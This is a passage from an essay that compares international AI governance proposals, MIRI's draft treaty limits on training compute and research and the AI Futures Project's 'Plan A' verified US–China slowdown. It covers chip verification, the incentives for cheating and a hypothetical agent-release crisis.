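These limits are strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a single group of chips that small could not do much in secret.

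Better methods would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match what takes 10²⁴ operations today while staying below 10²². The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

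Counting chips would be the easier part of enforcement. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They note that no comparable test can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do.

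MIRI's limits on chips and training mostly avoid this problem, but its ban on research does not. Inspectors would have to interview the people able to do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands of them, and hope that someone reports a secret project.

If a country broke the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI project. That last step resembles MAIM, except that the parties would have agreed beforehand what would trigger it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have spent years solving the problems of controlling AI and agree which methods work. Governments would also need strong safeguards against misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI carefully. All this could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that in the meantime the world would forgo some useful AI and the United States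 would lose its lead.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, would let AI development continue more slowly. The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It published the plan in July 2026 as a story about what governments should do, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the terms on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

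1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace the chips that already exist. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 percent.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.
4. Companies go on training and selling models, below a limit on ability that both countries raise at the same time.
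5. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts. They then spend up to ten years using these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Plan A also lets research continue, but companies have to publish it. If nobody finds a way to make superintelligence safe, the pause can go on indefinitely.

The plan would not save jobs. In the story, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and everyone receives a dividend from the wealth AI creates. But because governments would set the limit on AI's abilities, they would know roughly when the job losses were coming and could have the payments ready.

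China would have a better reason to accept Plan A than Stalin had to accept the Baruch Plan, because China is behind and a shared limit would let it catch up. *Introducing Plan A* describes the result as an enforced tie. US leaders would be hard to persuade, because the United States would lose its lead.

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, much as Osgood would have advised.

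### If the slowdown breaks down

A failed slowdown could leave the world worse off than no slowdown. Countries would keep building data centres while AI capabilities were capped, so a race that resumed several years later might start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters most if a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept AI from improving itself explosively. In that case, the slowdown would have created the danger by giving countries time to build more chips.

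Plan A deals with this by letting each side disable the other's computing. In Forethought's illustration, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips work only while China keeps sending them encrypted messages. Kokotajlo wants both sides, if the deal breaks down, to lose the data centres they built after it, so that they return roughly to where they started.

That would come unusually close to reversing escalation, but both countries would keep the methods they had learned in the meantime. Hospitals and banks might also depend on the chips by then, which would make either government reluctant to carry out the threat.

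### Whether cheating would pay

The more faithfully other countries hold back, the more a country that cheats stands to gain. If the world had 20 million chips like the H100, even 1.5 percent of them would be 300,000, about 150 times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on hidden chips would need more than ten years to achieve a decisive advantage. The longer a project takes, the more chances inspectors have to find it. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of finding it each year:

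| Time the secret project needs | Chance that nobody finds it |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 64% |
| 5 years | 33% |
| 10 years | 11% |

If a cheat would gain 100 by succeeding and lose 50 by getting caught, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of going undetected is above one third. That makes a two-year project worth starting, but not a ten-year one. The case for Plan A therefore depends heavily on the ten-year estimate. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is still very uncertain about secret projects.

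*Introducing Plan A* says the agreement could work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disagrees. He points out that governments would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the systems it needs don't exist yet, and some of the central work hasn't started or isn't on track.

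*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a discussion of MIRI's proposal, suggests another reason not to cheat. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which helps its owner against opponents, a superintelligence that nobody could control would also kill the people who built it. A government that believed this would be discouraged from cheating. The argument is much weaker in the Monday scenario, because a government that wanted only a human-level agent might reasonably expect to control it.

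Agreements also fail as leaders and circumstances change, so slowdowns, like restraint, face the problem of binding a leader's successors. *Introducing Plan A* cites the end of New START and the collapse of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as reasons to achieve the plan's aims within a decade or two. MIRI's draft would probably have to last through many more elections than Plan A.

Critics also fear that governments would use chip controls to watch their own citizens. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A against this charge, but admits that the rules might have to cover ordinary electronics. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to cap it, or require chips that people couldn't use to train AI. In reply to a similar objection, Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would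 be a much greater threat to freedom. That is a reason to accept some monitoring, but it doesn't show that governments would keep it narrow.

### A release on Monday, a crisis on Tuesday

None of the proposals deals with exactly this scenario, but their logic suggests what each would involve if governments began only after the release:

| | First day | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
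| Restraint | The president promises not to threaten China's survival and calls Xi | Chinese experts test whether the agent will help to plan an attack | Congress restricts first strikes, and the US moves chips to a third country |
| Resilience | Each government relies on whatever defences and backups it already has | Engineers use the agent to repair important software | Companies spread out their data centres, and armed forces build new defences |
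| Slowdown | The company suspends the agent, and both governments order a halt to large training runs | Inspectors count chips at data centres that each side has declared | The first monitoring equipment arrives, and the two sides negotiate limits on running agents |

On Tuesday, restraint would consist mostly of words. Beijing would learn little from a telephone call unless chips were already abroad or a law already prevented the president from attacking on his own. Tests of the public agent would help somewhat, but Beijing couldn't rule out that the American military had a version that obeyed any order. Within a year, the agent might also have helped design weapons that need no AI to operate. Restraint is likely to fail if Beijing is already convinced it will soon be helpless.

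Existing defences would help most on the first day, because they don't depend on the other side's reply. If Chinese leaders trusted their submarines and mobile missiles to survive, they could spend weeks finding out what the agent could do. But a country can't spread out its data centres overnight, or quickly teach hospital staff to work without computers. Resilience could also fail if the agent made it possible to find the submarines. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is about conflict between states, so it wouldn't help the office workers whose employers bought the agent on Monday.

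A slowdown already in force would probably have prevented the release, because the company couldn't have trained the agent openly. If the release happened anyway, Beijing would know on Tuesday that someone had broken the agreement. It could demand an inspection or, under Plan A, stop the messages that kept American chips running. Stopping the messages within hours would be risky, since the company might have deceived Washington too. The two governments would need to agree in advance how long Beijing should wait for an explanation.

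Without an agreement already in place, limits on training would come too late. Scher and colleagues concede that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train. This requires more intrusive inspection, because auditors would need to know what customers were using the chips for, not just how many chips there were.

The company could suspend a hosted agent, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it couldn't recall published weights. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a model the size of R1, so people could run an agent no larger than R1 without breaking MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips.

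The plans can also conflict. Spreading data centres over many sites makes them harder to destroy, but inspectors want chips in a few places they can watch. Restraint and Plan A are more compatible. Chips that the United States kept in a third country could serve as the deposit backing its promise not to attack, and China could also have them switched off if American companies secretly resumed the race.

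Even a successful plan would resemble the Cold War in some ways. Resilience would produce something like the calmer years of the Cold War, when both sides were heavily armed but less afraid of a surprise attack. Under Plan A, each country would hold the other's data centres hostage, much as each superpower once held the other's cities. A mistake would do far less harm than it would have then, at least until people's lives depended on the data centres.

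Governments can start some of the groundwork before they choose a plan. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, argues that research done now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Monitoring equipment that takes two years to develop won't help with an agent that appears next week, so it makes sense to fund its development before the two countries agree on what to monitor.
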